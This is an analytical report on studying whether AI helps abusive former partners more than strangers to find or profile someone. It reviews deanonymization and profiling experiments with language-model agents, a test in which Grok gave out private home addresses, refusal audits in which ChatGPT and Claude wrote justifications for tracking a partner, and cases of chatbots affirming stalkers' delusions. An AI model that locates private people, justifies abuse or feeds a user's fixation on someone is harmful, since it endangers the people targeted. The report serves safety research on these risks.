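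*Snooping on Mobile Phones* estimated that 31% of its 1,381 participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had snooped in the previous year. Weighted to match the US population, the estimate was about one adult in five. Boing Boing wrote that 31% "admitted" to snooping, but the method produces no individual admissions. Greater honesty probably explains part of the difference from the earlier 9%, but it is impossible to say how much because the two surveys also differed in wording and participants.

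To protect respondents, a list experiment hides which of them snooped, so researchers cannot ask the snoopers how they got in. Marques, Guerreiro and colleagues (2018) studied that question in *Non-Stranger Danger* using 102 written stories, which the 2019 paper analyses further. The participants had either looked at the phone of someone they knew or had someone they knew look at theirs. They wrote as uninvolved narrators, using invented names for both people, and the researchers did not ask which of the two they had been. Of the 93 stories that made the relationship clear, 58 were about intimate partners.

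Sixty-one stories explained what happened with the phone's lock:

| How the person got in | Stories | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| The owner had set no lock | 16 | The phone |
| The lock was on but not active at the time | 5 | The phone at the right moment |
| The person had watched the owner enter the code | 12 | Time together, then the phone |
| The person already knew the code | 22 | The code and the phone |
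| The person guessed the code | 6 | Facts about the owner, or a weak code, and the phone |

In 21 of the 61 stories, having the phone was enough. In another 12, the person with the phone had also learned the code by spending time near the owner. Only six involved guessing, which is all the security-question experiment measured. The participants volunteered because they had such an incident to describe, so these proportions are not population rates. But they suggest that an experiment limited to guessing would miss most of what people close to the target do.

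The 2018 paper attributes the insiders' success to trust, physical proximity and knowledge of the target, and argues that these depend on one another. One phone owner shared a code so that someone could make a call, and that person later used it to snoop. Changing the code afterwards could have looked like an accusation. Proximity provided the opportunity. In 82 of the 85 stories that described one, the owner had left the phone unattended, often while in the bathroom or asleep. In two others, the insider used a second device, such as a tablet synced with the phone, which is close to Mark's situation.

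A passcode is hard to classify because it is a piece of knowledge that can also give access, as a login does. It makes sense for an uplift study to count a known code as access when the searcher can also reach the phone, and to count a birthday that helps him guess the code as prior knowledge. Mark can't use his former girlfriend's code on a phone across town, but her birthday might still help him get into an account he can reach remotely.

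### How much of this applies to finding a person?

Schechter and colleagues tested questions that webmail providers used in March 2008, and the Facebook test is only a few years newer, so the exact percentages can't be applied to today's accounts. A bigger problem is that the tasks differ. The answer to a question about a first pet never changes, and a partner may have heard it years ago, but he has to work out a new address from other facts. His lead over a stranger could be larger or smaller than in the guessing experiment.

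The phone stories also differ from a search for someone who has moved away, as the phone's owner was often in the next room. People read messages in 61 of the 102 stories, and the usual motive was to learn about or influence the owner's relationships with other people.

Because the people in the study were cooperating, the guessing results could understate or overstate how well an abuser would do. An acquaintance in a study has little to gain from a right answer and may give up sooner than an angry former husband would. But the participants were not hiding from the person guessing, while a woman who has left an abusive partner may have replaced her true answers with false ones.

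None of these studies had an AI arm, so they don't measure uplift, but they are useful for planning the control arm. They suggest that people who know the target will start from a higher baseline, where a ceiling effect is more likely.

A study of people-finding could also adapt the design of the security-question experiment. For each consenting target, researchers could recruit one person who knows the target well and one who does not. A real friend knows things that nobody would think to put on a fact sheet, such as which cousin the target would call in a crisis, but researchers could not tell which piece of knowledge made the difference. Giving strangers a fact sheet solves that problem but leaves out the knowledge that only a friend would have. Researchers could give the sheet to some strangers and not others, then compare both groups with the real friends to see how much of the friends'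 advantage the sheet captured.

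## How much can AI find about a stranger?

The people who guessed security answers and opened phones had no help from AI. In 2026, several research teams published tests in which an AI agent works alone, starting with roughly what a stranger might know. These tests measure the agent's capability, not uplift.

Finding someone can mean any of four tasks. Identifying a person means putting a name to an anonymous account or an unnamed face. Profiling means collecting facts about someone whose name is already known. Finding an address means learning where the person lives or works now. Following movements means knowing where the person is at a given time and keeping that information current. An agent that does one of these well may fail at the next. For example, it may find a person's name and publications but not their address.

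The task that matters depends on the stalker. The man who followed a woman home from the station lacks only her name, while Mark already has a name and a large profile and wants only the new address.

### Putting a name to anonymous writing

Most of the research is about identifying people from what they have written or said. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers removed names, links and usernames, and gave an AI agent a summary of what remained. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25. It offered no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

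People who link an account to their real name are not hiding their identity, and Lermen and colleagues expect most pseudonymous accounts to be much harder to identify. They also estimate that the agent does in minutes what could take a human investigator hours, but they did not measure this with a control arm.

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) had a language model write 822 synthetic interviews about using AI at work, each based on public information about a real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They removed direct identifiers such as names, then tested how often 15 combinations of model and settings could identify the person behind each interview. The best five did so in 47% to 48% of cases.

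Many of those 822 people had public profiles, and more than half were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors. Even with web search switched off, three of the models identified between 15% and 28% of the subjects, which means their training data included information about those people. Training data is unlikely to include much about a more private person, such as a dental receptionist with a locked social media account.

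Wen and Li also tried to identify people in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic, an AI company, had published with identifying details removed. Of the 124 confident answers from the first pass, 61 named an individual, 60 pointed to the published interviews themselves, and three pointed to a business. The researchers then ran the doubtful cases again and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. That left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these matches, and they could still be wrong because an agent can make the same mistake in all four runs.

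The 48% and 3.4% figures come from different tests, so they aren't a high and a low estimate of the same thing. The synthetic interviews all describe people with a public web page, and the model that wrote them was told to include as many facts as it naturally could. A real interviewee may reveal only that he is a freelance artist. The test on the real interviews was also stricter and used a smaller model to search.

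A third study, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), drew partly on search histories that AOL released in 2006 with users' names removed. The researchers picked 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded any in which users had searched for their own names. For ten of the 40, an AI agent gave a name that the researchers could support with public sources.

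| Starting facts | Correctly identified | Wrong answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by 338 Hacker News users (Lermen and colleagues) | 67% | 10% of names given | $1 to $4 each |
| Real interviews with 33 scientists (Lermen and colleagues) | 9, judged by hand | 2 of 11 names given | $1 to $4 each |
| 822 synthetic interviews (Wen and Li) | 47% to 48%, best five | 3% to 11% of confident names, six strongest | No dollar figure |
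| 1,250 real interviews (Wen and Li) | 43, unconfirmed | Unknown | No dollar figure |
| 40 selected search histories (Ko and colleagues) | 10, corroborated | Unknown | No dollar figure |

The rows cannot be ranked because the targets, starting facts and standards of proof all differ. More generally, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) found no shared benchmark for comparing such systems in the 74 studies they reviewed for *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*. The rows are also not fully independent, because all three teams used Anthropic's interviews with scientists and may have identified some of the same people. Ko and colleagues report six identifications from those interviews.

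A wrong name can send the searcher to someone else's home. In the synthetic interviews, models sometimes chose another answer even when the right person was in their search results. In 82% of those cases, they named a specific, unrelated person. A model's stated confidence helps, but interpreting it takes some experience. For the six strongest set-ups, between 89% and 97% of the names marked "high" or "very high" were right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, names marked "very high" were right 97% of the time and those marked "high" were right 44% of the time, a difference that a first-time user would have no way of knowing.

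None of these tests starts with a first name and a blurred photograph, so they don't measure how likely Paul is to identify the woman from the bookshop.

### Looking for a known person's hidden account

A searcher may also know who the target is and want to find the account she uses under another name. Lermen and colleagues give a stalker targeting a victim as their example. For an abusive former partner whom she has blocked, this may be more useful than identifying the person behind an unknown account.

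Researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and used a system built on a language model to look for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts with the identifying details removed. When the system was set so that one answer in a hundred was wrong, it found the right account for 45% of people. An older matching method without a language model found 0.1%. When the researchers allowed one wrong answer in ten, the system found about 54%.

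At the same tolerance, the system found 68% of people when it searched 1,000 accounts and 55% when it searched 89,000. Knowing which small forum a woman uses would therefore help, but perhaps only modestly.

Everyone in this test had an account to find, which makes the error rate look lower than it would if some people had none. Suppose the system finds the right account for 54 in every 100 people who have one and picks a wrong account for another 6. Then 54 of its 60 answers are right, or 90%. If it searches for 1,000 women and only 100 have an account, it finds the right account for 54 of those 100 and a wrong one for 6. If it also picks a wrong account for 6% of the other 900, that adds 54 mistakes. Only 54 of its 114 answers are then right, or 47%, although the system itself hasn't changed.

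A former partner may know whether his target ever used the site, which would let him rule out many of the false leads. It is unclear whether the things he knows about her would help the system more than the jobs and schools listed on a LinkedIn profile.

### What extra starting facts add

Two of these studies varied how much the system knew about the target. Both used films, which makes the facts easy to count.

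Ko and colleagues used film ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names. They sampled 1,000 customers and gave an agent a few of one customer's ratings, with some of the scores and dates slightly wrong. The agent had to find that customer's record. They repeated this with three different samples and compared the agents with a matching program from 2008. The table gives the program's figures at the better of its two settings.

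| Ratings known | Matching program | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With two ratings, GPT-5 beat the program by 19 points. Its lead fell to 3 points with four ratings and to less than one with six or eight, a ceiling effect that arose because a few extra ratings let the program find nearly everyone. Claude 4.5, however, did worse than the program with two ratings, and its results varied widely between samples. These results compare AI with software, not with a person checking 1,000 records by hand, which would be very slow.

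In a harder test, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both a large forum and smaller ones, and treated each user's posts in the two places as if they came from separate accounts. The system matched the two halves for 3.1% of users when they had one film in common, and for 48.1% when they had ten or more. In both cases, one answer in ten was wrong. Some of the rise may have little to do with the number of films, since people who mention many films also tend to write more about each.

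One shared film barely helped to identify people on Reddit, while two ratings were enough to find most people on Netflix. The Netflix facts included a score and an approximate date, and there were about a tenth as many candidates. A study of people-finding could not treat "five starting facts" as a fixed amount of information, because a surname and a favourite colour would each count as one fact, even though a surname narrows the search much more.

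Researchers have paid less attention to how the kind of fact available affects what AI can find. Ko and colleagues invented pairs of small tables, one with identities and one without. Each table listed ten people, and exactly one person appeared in both. The details shared by the two tables were personal habits, places and times, or a mixture. In one version, the researchers asked an agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables. In another, they named the person to look for.

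Naming the target raised o4-mini's success rate from 48% to 72% and Claude 4.5's from 92% to 98%. Some improvement is expected, because naming the target reduces the possible pairs from 100 to ten, but GPT-5 stayed at 85%. Its success rate rose when the details were habits but fell from 90% to 65% when they were places and times. Most of that drop came from refusals, which rose from none to a quarter of cases. Ko and colleagues suspect that the model interpreted a name combined with locations as tracking. Each figure for places and times is based on only 20 invented cases, so one case changes it by five percentage points.

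Starting facts can also be wrong, as many of Mark's will be in a few years. Wen and Li tested a similar case on 143 of their synthetic interviews, each already solved by at least one model. They replaced the identifying facts they could find with plausible false ones, such as a different city or employer. Average success across 12 set-ups fell from 75% to 34%, though the strongest model still named the right person in 57% of cases. The replacements missed some passages, and several models' outputs pointed out the contradictions and attributed them to errors in the transcript.

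Blanking out the names of people, places and organisations lowered the average much less, to 62%. Most of the identifying information was ordinary description, such as a role mentioned together with a project and the years it lasted. A former partner knows many such details, including some that never went online, but an agent can use only those that match something public.

None of these results concerns finding an address. The two closest tests, described below, each gave the AI one fixed kind of starting information, so they cannot show what an extra fact adds. A sister's street or the day of a weekly visit is also a very different kind of fact from a film rating. The film results make it plausible that the first few good facts help a searcher a lot and that further ones help less, but they do not show how many facts it takes to reach that point when someone is looking for another person's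 home.

### Building a profile from a name

Profiling is the only task here on which researchers have compared an agent with human searchers. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) profiled 30 consenting computer scientists, chosen at random from the first authors at a recent conference, starting with each person's full name and main affiliation. The researchers built an agent for the task, ran it with several models, and checked every fact by hand. Three doctoral students in computer science, whom the paper calls human experts, did the same task without the agent.

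| Searcher | Facts per person | Share correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Purpose-built agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Purpose-built agent with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Ordinary GPT-4o with search and extended reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 5 minutes |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 89 correct facts and 7 wrong ones for each person, at a cost of less than $3. It found nearly six times as many correct facts as the students did and took only slightly longer.

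The table compares an agent with people, whereas an uplift study would have given the agent to only some of the students. The table can't show whether students with the agent would have done better than the agent alone, perhaps by discarding facts about someone else with the same name, or worse, perhaps by stopping once they had a page of material.

The last row shows GPT-4o used as a normal chatbot, which is closer to what an ordinary person has. It found fewer facts than the students. Most of the agent's advantage therefore came from software that the researchers had written around the model, and neither Mark nor most other people could write it. This obstacle may not last, because all the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer assistants carry out long searches without special software.

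The number of facts found is also a poor measure of danger, because finding one current address would do more harm than finding 90 publications and awards. The count gives a prize the same weight as a home town, and accomplishments and online profiles made up the largest share of what the agent found. Chen and colleagues asked a separate group of 60 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how sensitive different kinds of information would be in a stranger's hands. Accomplishments scored 3.1 and location scored 6.9.

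Academics are unusually easy to profile. They have to publish under their own names, usually with an employer attached, and universities and publishers keep the pages online for years. A full name and a university will often point to just one person. Chen and colleagues chose academics partly because this makes them a near worst case, and partly because their records are easy to verify. Wen and Li found a large effect of occupation in their own test, where confident answers identified 51% of professors and 6% of actors, averaged over all the models. Actors are not obscure, but they share each credit with the rest of the cast, while a professor's combination of university and research topic may be unique.

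A second test by Chen and colleagues partly answers the objection. They ran the agent, with GPT-4.1, on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. It found an average of 68 valid facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers, who each checked their own results, judged 92% of its facts accurate. Public exposure is evidently not limited to academics. But people who volunteer for an audit of their online traces differ from people who have just fled from someone, and the paper does not report what facts the agent started with for this group.

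### Finding an address

Chen and colleagues put home addresses in the same category as current location and past addresses. When the agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% of the facts it reported in that category were correct. This figure measures the accuracy of the agent's claims, not the share of people whose home it found, so the agent could have reached 83% without finding anyone's home address.

A test by journalists comes closer to the question. The news site Futurism gave Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reports these results from the free version:

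| Outcome | Number of names |
|---|---|
| Correct current home address | 10 |
| Former home address | 7 |
| Correct work address | 4 |
| Details of other people | About 12 |
| Refusal | 1 |

The numbers add up to 34, so at least one is approximate or two of the categories overlap. At least one answer that listed several people included the right person's current address. Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives.

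Three in ten is a high rate for a free product given only a name, but the test was small and informal. The article does not explain how the journalists chose the 33 people, and a common name would be much harder to search than a rare one. Dupré acknowledges that such addresses are already in online databases, although these can be crowded and hard to use. Nobody searched for the same 33 people without AI, so the test doesn't show how many of the ten addresses a patient person with a search engine would have found, and therefore how much uplift the AI provided.

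The same answers would help some searchers more than others. A former address might give Paul a start, and a workplace might be all he needs. Mark already knows where his girlfriend works and where she used to live, because she lived with him. Only her current home address would tell him anything new, and she moved there three weeks ago. Of the 17 home addresses Grok attributed to the right person, seven were out of date, though nothing suggests those people had moved recently or were trying to hide.

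Prior knowledge also helps a searcher judge an answer. Mark could pick the right woman from a list of eight with the same name by her age or her sister's name, and he would recognise an old address. Paul would have to visit or investigate each possibility, and he might settle on the wrong woman. A score that counts only whether the correct address appears somewhere in the answer would not capture this difference.

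### Following movements

An address does not tell a stalker when someone will be there. For that he needs her routine, or her location as it changes.

The nearest evidence is a single case described by Chen and colleagues. From a volunteer's public posts, none of them sensitive alone, the agent worked out a weekly journey between two cities and the location of the family home. The volunteer confirmed that this was correct and was deeply shocked. Chen and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and do not report how many of the other 29 volunteers had a routine that the agent could find, or how often it inferred a wrong one.

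A routine inferred from old posts may predict a person's movements well enough for someone who wants to wait outside a café, but the prediction fails when the target changes her habits or stops posting, as many stalking victims do. Keeping track of her requires a current source of information, such as a shared account or a device she carries, and a better search agent would not provide one.

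## Do AI assistants respond differently to partners and strangers?

An agent's score shows what AI can find when it carries out the request. Commercial assistants sometimes refuse, and if they refuse one group more often than the other, the same model will help partners and strangers by different amounts. Usually, an assistant's only information about the relationship is what the user writes, so researchers can test the effect of the stated relationship by changing a few words.

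### The same request about a wife and about a stranger

Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested this in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. On 21 December 2025 they sent 1,600 requests to each of six AI systems. Every request asked for a short message in which an abuser justifies his behaviour in the first person. They varied his relationship to the woman, the kind of abuse, whether she had ever consented, and how strongly she had resisted, from going quiet to blocking him or consulting a lawyer. That made 320 combinations, each in five slightly different wordings.

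The researchers counted a response as a non-refusal if it contained the justification, even with a warning. Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash refused fewer than 1% of requests, so the relationship could make almost no difference to their refusal rates. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%. The table shows how often these two did not refuse, first across all four kinds of abuse and then for tracking and monitoring alone.

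| Relationship in the request | ChatGPT 5.2, all | ChatGPT 5.2, tracking | Claude Sonnet 4.5, all | Claude Sonnet 4.5, tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married or living together | 15.3% | 19 of 80 | 9.4% | 19 of 80 |
| Long-term partner | 19.1% | 19 of 80 | 4.1% | 11 of 80 |
| Former partner | 2.2% | 3 of 80 | 2.2% | 4 of 80 |
| Dating, not yet a couple | 4.4% | 3 of 80 | 0.9% | 2 of 80 |
| Stranger | 3.4% | 4 of 80 | 0.3% | 1 of 80 |

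Both systems were much more willing to justify abuse of a current partner than abuse of a stranger. Claude was weakest on tracking, which accounted for 37 of the 54 times it did not refuse and all 11 cases in which it wrote the justification without any warning.

However, most partners who stalk are former partners, and the pattern largely disappears for them. ChatGPT complied with 7 of 320 requests about a former partner and 11 of 320 about a stranger. The figures for Claude were 7 and 1. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the numbers are too small to rule out a real one, especially for Claude. When the former partner had blocked the man, reported him or sought legal advice, both systems refused all 80 requests. If Mark described the woman he is looking for as his ex, these results give little reason to expect either system to treat him more leniently than Paul.

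Refusals did not always become more common as the situation became more serious. ChatGPT complied with 5 of 160 requests about a wife or long-term partner who had clearly told the man to stop, but with 33 of 160 when she had gone further and taken defensive action. A study that used only two or three scripted situations could therefore give a misleading picture of a system's safeguards.

### How much the wording matters

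Lyu and colleagues gave each system 300 pairs of requests that differed only in a phrase describing the woman. In one version she was the man's wife, fiancée or long-term partner, and in the other she was a stranger, someone he barely knew or an acquaintance from work. No pair described a former partner. ChatGPT produced 4.4 times as many non-refusals for the partner version as for the other, and Claude produced 10.8 times as many.

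Lyu and colleagues publish these ratios without the rates behind them. They also deliberately drew more pairs from situations in which systems had already failed to refuse, because a pair shows no difference between partners and strangers if both versions are refused. That choice probably raised the rates a good deal, but it doesn't seem to have inflated the ratios, since those in the larger test are similar or higher. In that test, ChatGPT complied with 17.2% of requests about a wife or long-term partner and 3.4% of those about a stranger, a ratio of 5. Claude's rates were 6.7% and 0.3%, a ratio of about 21, but the lower rate rests on a single response.

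The pattern was stable in the short run. When the researchers sent the requests that had succeeded to the same system again in new conversations, on the same day and a week later, ChatGPT and Claude complied again with 96% to 100% of them. The pattern may not have lasted longer, because companies can change how a system refuses with every new version.

It is unclear why the relationship matters. Lyu and colleagues suggest that training text about couples mixes ordinary conflict with abuse, which makes a harmful request harder to recognise, or that words like "wife" carry associations with reconciliation and legitimate authority. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the systems were able to refuse. When the researchers added a preamble citing European Union law on violence against women, the six systems refused 1,918 of 1,920 requests, including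 nearly all the requests that four of them had previously accepted.

The study's main limitation here is that it asked models to write a justification for tracking a woman rather than to find her, and a system might refuse one request but fulfill the other. The study did not cover doxing, which means publishing someone's private details. The researchers sent single requests in English directly to the models, without the instructions a company may add in its own app, and did not persist after a refusal as a determined person might.

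### Questions that abusers may have asked

Lyu and colleagues wrote their own requests, whereas Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) worked partly from questions that real people had posted online. Their paper, *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, mainly examines how well chatbots help survivors. They gathered questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora, and marked some as "potentially adversarial" because they seemed to come from people who wanted to commit abuse. Most of these came from the two websites.

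Two researchers labelled the questions independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. Of the 193 questions in the final set, 139 were non-adversarial and 54 were adversarial. The labels are judgements about intent based on the text of each post. Someone who asks what monitoring software works on a particular phone may be a jealous husband, a parent, or a woman who is afraid that her husband has installed it.

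The researchers tested two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots built for survivors of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. They report that all four could assist an abuser and that Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the adversarial questions. They give no separate rate for GPT-4o or Claude, and they don't state how many questions that fraction is based on. They evaluated 49 responses from each survivor chatbot by hand, and only six of those were to adversarial questions, so "two-thirds" could mean four out of six.

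These results show that models from 2024 and early 2025 sometimes answered such questions, and that building a chatbot for survivors did not prevent it. They don't give a compliance rate that a later study could use. The researchers also asked the chatbots every question in a set-up designed for survivors, so an ordinary user might have received different answers. Prakash and colleagues did not compare partners with strangers.

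### What stalkers have reportedly used chatbots for

Court cases and press reports describe how some people have used chatbots, rather than how chatbots respond in tests. These uses fall into four kinds: locating (finding out where someone is), writing (producing messages, posts or documents), planning (working out how to approach, follow or harm the person), and validation (getting the chatbot to agree with a belief about the person, such as that she is secretly in love with the user or has wronged him).

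| Case | Relationship | Reported uses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Doe's ex-boyfriend | Former partner | Writing, validation | Allegations in a civil suit |
| Pennsylvania podcaster | Unclear | Validation | Press accounts of chat screenshots |
| Former fiancé | Partner, then former partner | Validation, probably writing | The woman's account, and posts that a journalist reviewed |
| Woman who messaged a couple | Barely knew them | Validation, some planning | Her own account |

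The first case began in April 2026, when an anonymous woman sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco (Edelson PC, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). She alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports that made her appear disturbed and dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). He then allegedly sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. The Decoder reports that she also alleges OpenAI received at least three warnings about him and that an employee restored his account after the company's safety system had blocked it.

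Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May, when the court was to consider a longer ban. A temporary order like this protects someone while a case continues, but does not establish that her allegations are true. The woman had told the court that the man would certainly go back to ChatGPT for planning. The table does not list this as a use because it is a prediction.

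The complaint does claim uplift, asserting that without GPT-4o the man could not have produced such long and authoritative-looking documents so quickly or in such numbers. This is plausible, but a single case has no control arm. A verdict would not settle it either, because the suit argues a different point, that GPT-4o was defectively designed, according to Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026).

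The other three cases come from Dupré's *AI Delusions Are Leading to Domestic Abuse, Harassment, and Stalking*, which identifies at least ten cases in which a chatbot fed someone's fixation on a real person. Prosecutors have charged the Pennsylvania man, a podcaster, with stalking at least 11 women in several states. The indictment is only an accusation and concerns his alleged conduct toward the women. The evidence about ChatGPT's role comes from screenshots in which it affirmed his beliefs.

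The former fiancé had turned to ChatGPT for "therapy" when the relationship was in trouble. He sent the woman screenshots of ChatGPT diagnosing her with personality disorders, and after they separated he posted videos in which he seemed to be reading from AI-generated scripts. He also published her full name and her children's names and ages, which he would have known without AI's help after several years as her partner. The woman who messaged a couple believed she shared a divine bond with them. ChatGPT supported the belief and, by her account, told her she had to meet the man.

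None of these is a documented case of a chatbot helping someone locate a victim. Despite its headline, IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a chatbot that encouraged the delusions of Jane Doe's ex-boyfriend, who evidently already knew who her friends, relatives and clients were. The other reports describe false documents and harassment.

The absence of reported cases in which stalkers used AI to locate their victims is weak evidence that they don't use it that way. Journalists and lawyers learn about stalkers' AI use when the harassment is conspicuous, and often because the stalkers showed other people what the chatbot had written. A stalker who privately asks an assistant for an address leaves nothing for the victim to notice, and if he turns up at her door, she may never learn how he found it.

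Stand-ins in an uplift study search because the researchers ask them to, so the study can measure whether AI makes them better at searching but not whether it would have made them want to start. Dupré quotes Alan Underwood, a psychologist at the United Kingdom's National Stalking Clinic, who says that chatbots offer an outlet with very little risk of rejection or challenge and can amplify a user's beliefs. If he is right, validation may lead some people to stalk who otherwise would not have, and a study that scores only completed searches would miss that harm.

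### How refusals change measured uplift

Suppose an AI system that never refuses would raise success by 20 percentage points for partners and strangers alike. If safeguards then refused 25% of the partners and 75% of the strangers, and those refused did exactly as well as the control arm, the uplift would fall to 0.75 × 20 = 15 points for partners and 0.25 × 20 = 5 points for strangers. The whole difference would come from the refusals, but a reader who saw only these two results might conclude that AI is three times as useful to someone who knows the target.

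If *u* is the uplift when the system always answers and *r* is the share of participants it refuses, the uplift with safeguards is (1 − *r*) × *u*. This assumes that refusals take no time and are no more common among the people AI would have helped most. In a two-hour study, someone who spends half an hour arguing with an assistant may do worse than someone who goes straight to a search engine, so the uplift could be negative.

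It is unclear whether partners would meet fewer refusals than strangers in a search task. The audit by Lyu and colleagues suggests that current partners would, but the little evidence from search tasks may point the other way. In the experiment with invented tables by Ko and colleagues, GPT-5 began to refuse when a name was combined with places and times, the details Mark would enter. A stranger who has only a name gives the assistant less reason to refuse, and Grok almost never refused the journalists who asked it for addresses. Safeguards might therefore reduce Mark's uplift more than Paul's.

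The assistant's responses also depend on what participants choose to reveal. A participant playing Mark might describe the woman as his girlfriend, as his ex, or not at all, and the assistant cannot check. Researchers would need to keep the full conversations, because a participant's assigned profile does not show which relationship the assistant was responding to.

A study that leaves the safeguards on measures how much a particular product helps each group as the company offers it. Researchers can also turn the safeguards off to measure how much the model could help if the safeguards failed, or if another company released an equally capable model without them. If a study includes both conditions, the difference in results shows how much the safeguards protect against each group.

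That protection also depends on whether participants may switch assistants. Four of the six systems in the audit almost never refused, so a person who could try several would soon have found one that complied. A study that limited every participant to a single strict assistant would overstate how much that assistant's refusals hinder people who can use others.

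## How do prior knowledge and skill change measured uplift?

Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing how much AI helps partners and strangers locate someone. Existing studies each cover part of the question. In studies without AI, acquaintances have guessed security answers, and Turk and Hutchings gave tracking devices to 40 of 91 players in a student game. AI agents have searched from different starting facts, but without a human user. *Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Kim, 2026) summarizes a test of commercial AI products on four invented scenarios of coercive control, but mentions no comparison between people with and without AI.

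A company or government may have run such a trial privately. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, three were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. They list the subjects as biology, software, cybersecurity, medicine, social science and an unspecified "other". For now, any prediction about abusive partners and stranger stalkers has to come from reasoning about how AI would help each group, checked against trials in other fields.

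### Knowledge can replace AI or make it more useful

Prior knowledge substitutes for an AI assistant's help, in the economist's sense, when the assistant would only find what the searcher already knows. For example, a man who already knows where his former girlfriend works gains nothing when the assistant correctly tells him.

Knowledge can also let a searcher do more with what the assistant finds, an effect economists call complementarity. Mark, for example, can rule out namesakes and old addresses. He can also ask a narrower question than Paul.

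Both effects can occur in the same search. Suppose each man first searches in his own way and turns to an assistant only if that fails. Call the chance that his own search succeeds *b*, and the chance that the assistant then leads him to the right address *a*. His success with AI is *b* + (1 − *b*) × *a*, so the uplift is

(1 − *b*) × *a*.

Suppose the assistant offers four addresses, and the right one is among them 60% of the time. Paul cannot tell them apart, so he picks correctly 15% of the time. Mark can always rule out two wrong ones, so he picks correctly 30% of the time. If Paul's own search works 5% of the time, his uplift is 0.95 × 15, or about 14 percentage points. If Mark's own search works 40% of the time, his uplift is 0.60 × 30 = 18 points, which is more than Paul's even though Mark is much better at searching without help. But if Mark's own search works 70% of the time, his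 uplift is only 0.30 × 30 = 9 points.

Mark's knowledge raises *b*, which lowers his uplift, but it also raises *a*, which increases it. With these numbers, he gains more than Paul if his own search succeeds no more than about half the time. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either quantity for a real search. The model also assumes that the assistant does equally well whether or not the man's own search would have worked. This probably overstates the assistant's usefulness, because a woman careful enough to defeat Mark's own search has probably left less online for the assistant to find.

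What an abuser believes about his former partner can also be wrong. If Mark is certain that his former girlfriend would never live in a small town, he may reject the correct address because it is in one. That belief lowers *a*, and a stranger with no opinion about small towns would do better with the same list.

### Evidence for each effect

The closest evidence of substitution comes from a long virology task in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the system they needed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the control arm averaged 0.582 on this task and the AI arm 0.534, which is no real difference. Novices with AI outscored the control arm on the other seven problem sets.

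Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had less to contribute because participants were given the paper and only had to read it, not search the literature. Similarly, AI might have less to contribute to a search for a person when the searcher is a former partner who already knows a lot about them. However, nobody attempted the task without the paper, so it is unclear whether uplift would have appeared. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and some of the models refused to answer, either of which could have affected the result.

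The evidence for complementarity is also indirect. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes two randomized experiments on an AI search tool. In the first, people using the tool finished faster than people using a traditional search engine, and typed fewer but more complex queries. They were about as accurate when the AI's information was reliable, but they tended to rely on it even when it was wrong. In the second, users who saw coloured highlighting on information that might be wrong caught many more errors and made better decisions than users who didn't.

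The tool dates from 2023 and current ones are far better, but people still need some way to recognise a wrong answer. The experiment used highlighting to warn them, and Mark's memory could serve the same purpose.

Hong and colleagues saw what can happen without such a check. One task in their laboratory trial was molecular cloning, in which participants had to choose and join pieces of DNA. The AI models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control arm but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. A stranger using an assistant might similarly settle on an address sooner but be no more likely to have the right one.

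### Skill covers two different abilities

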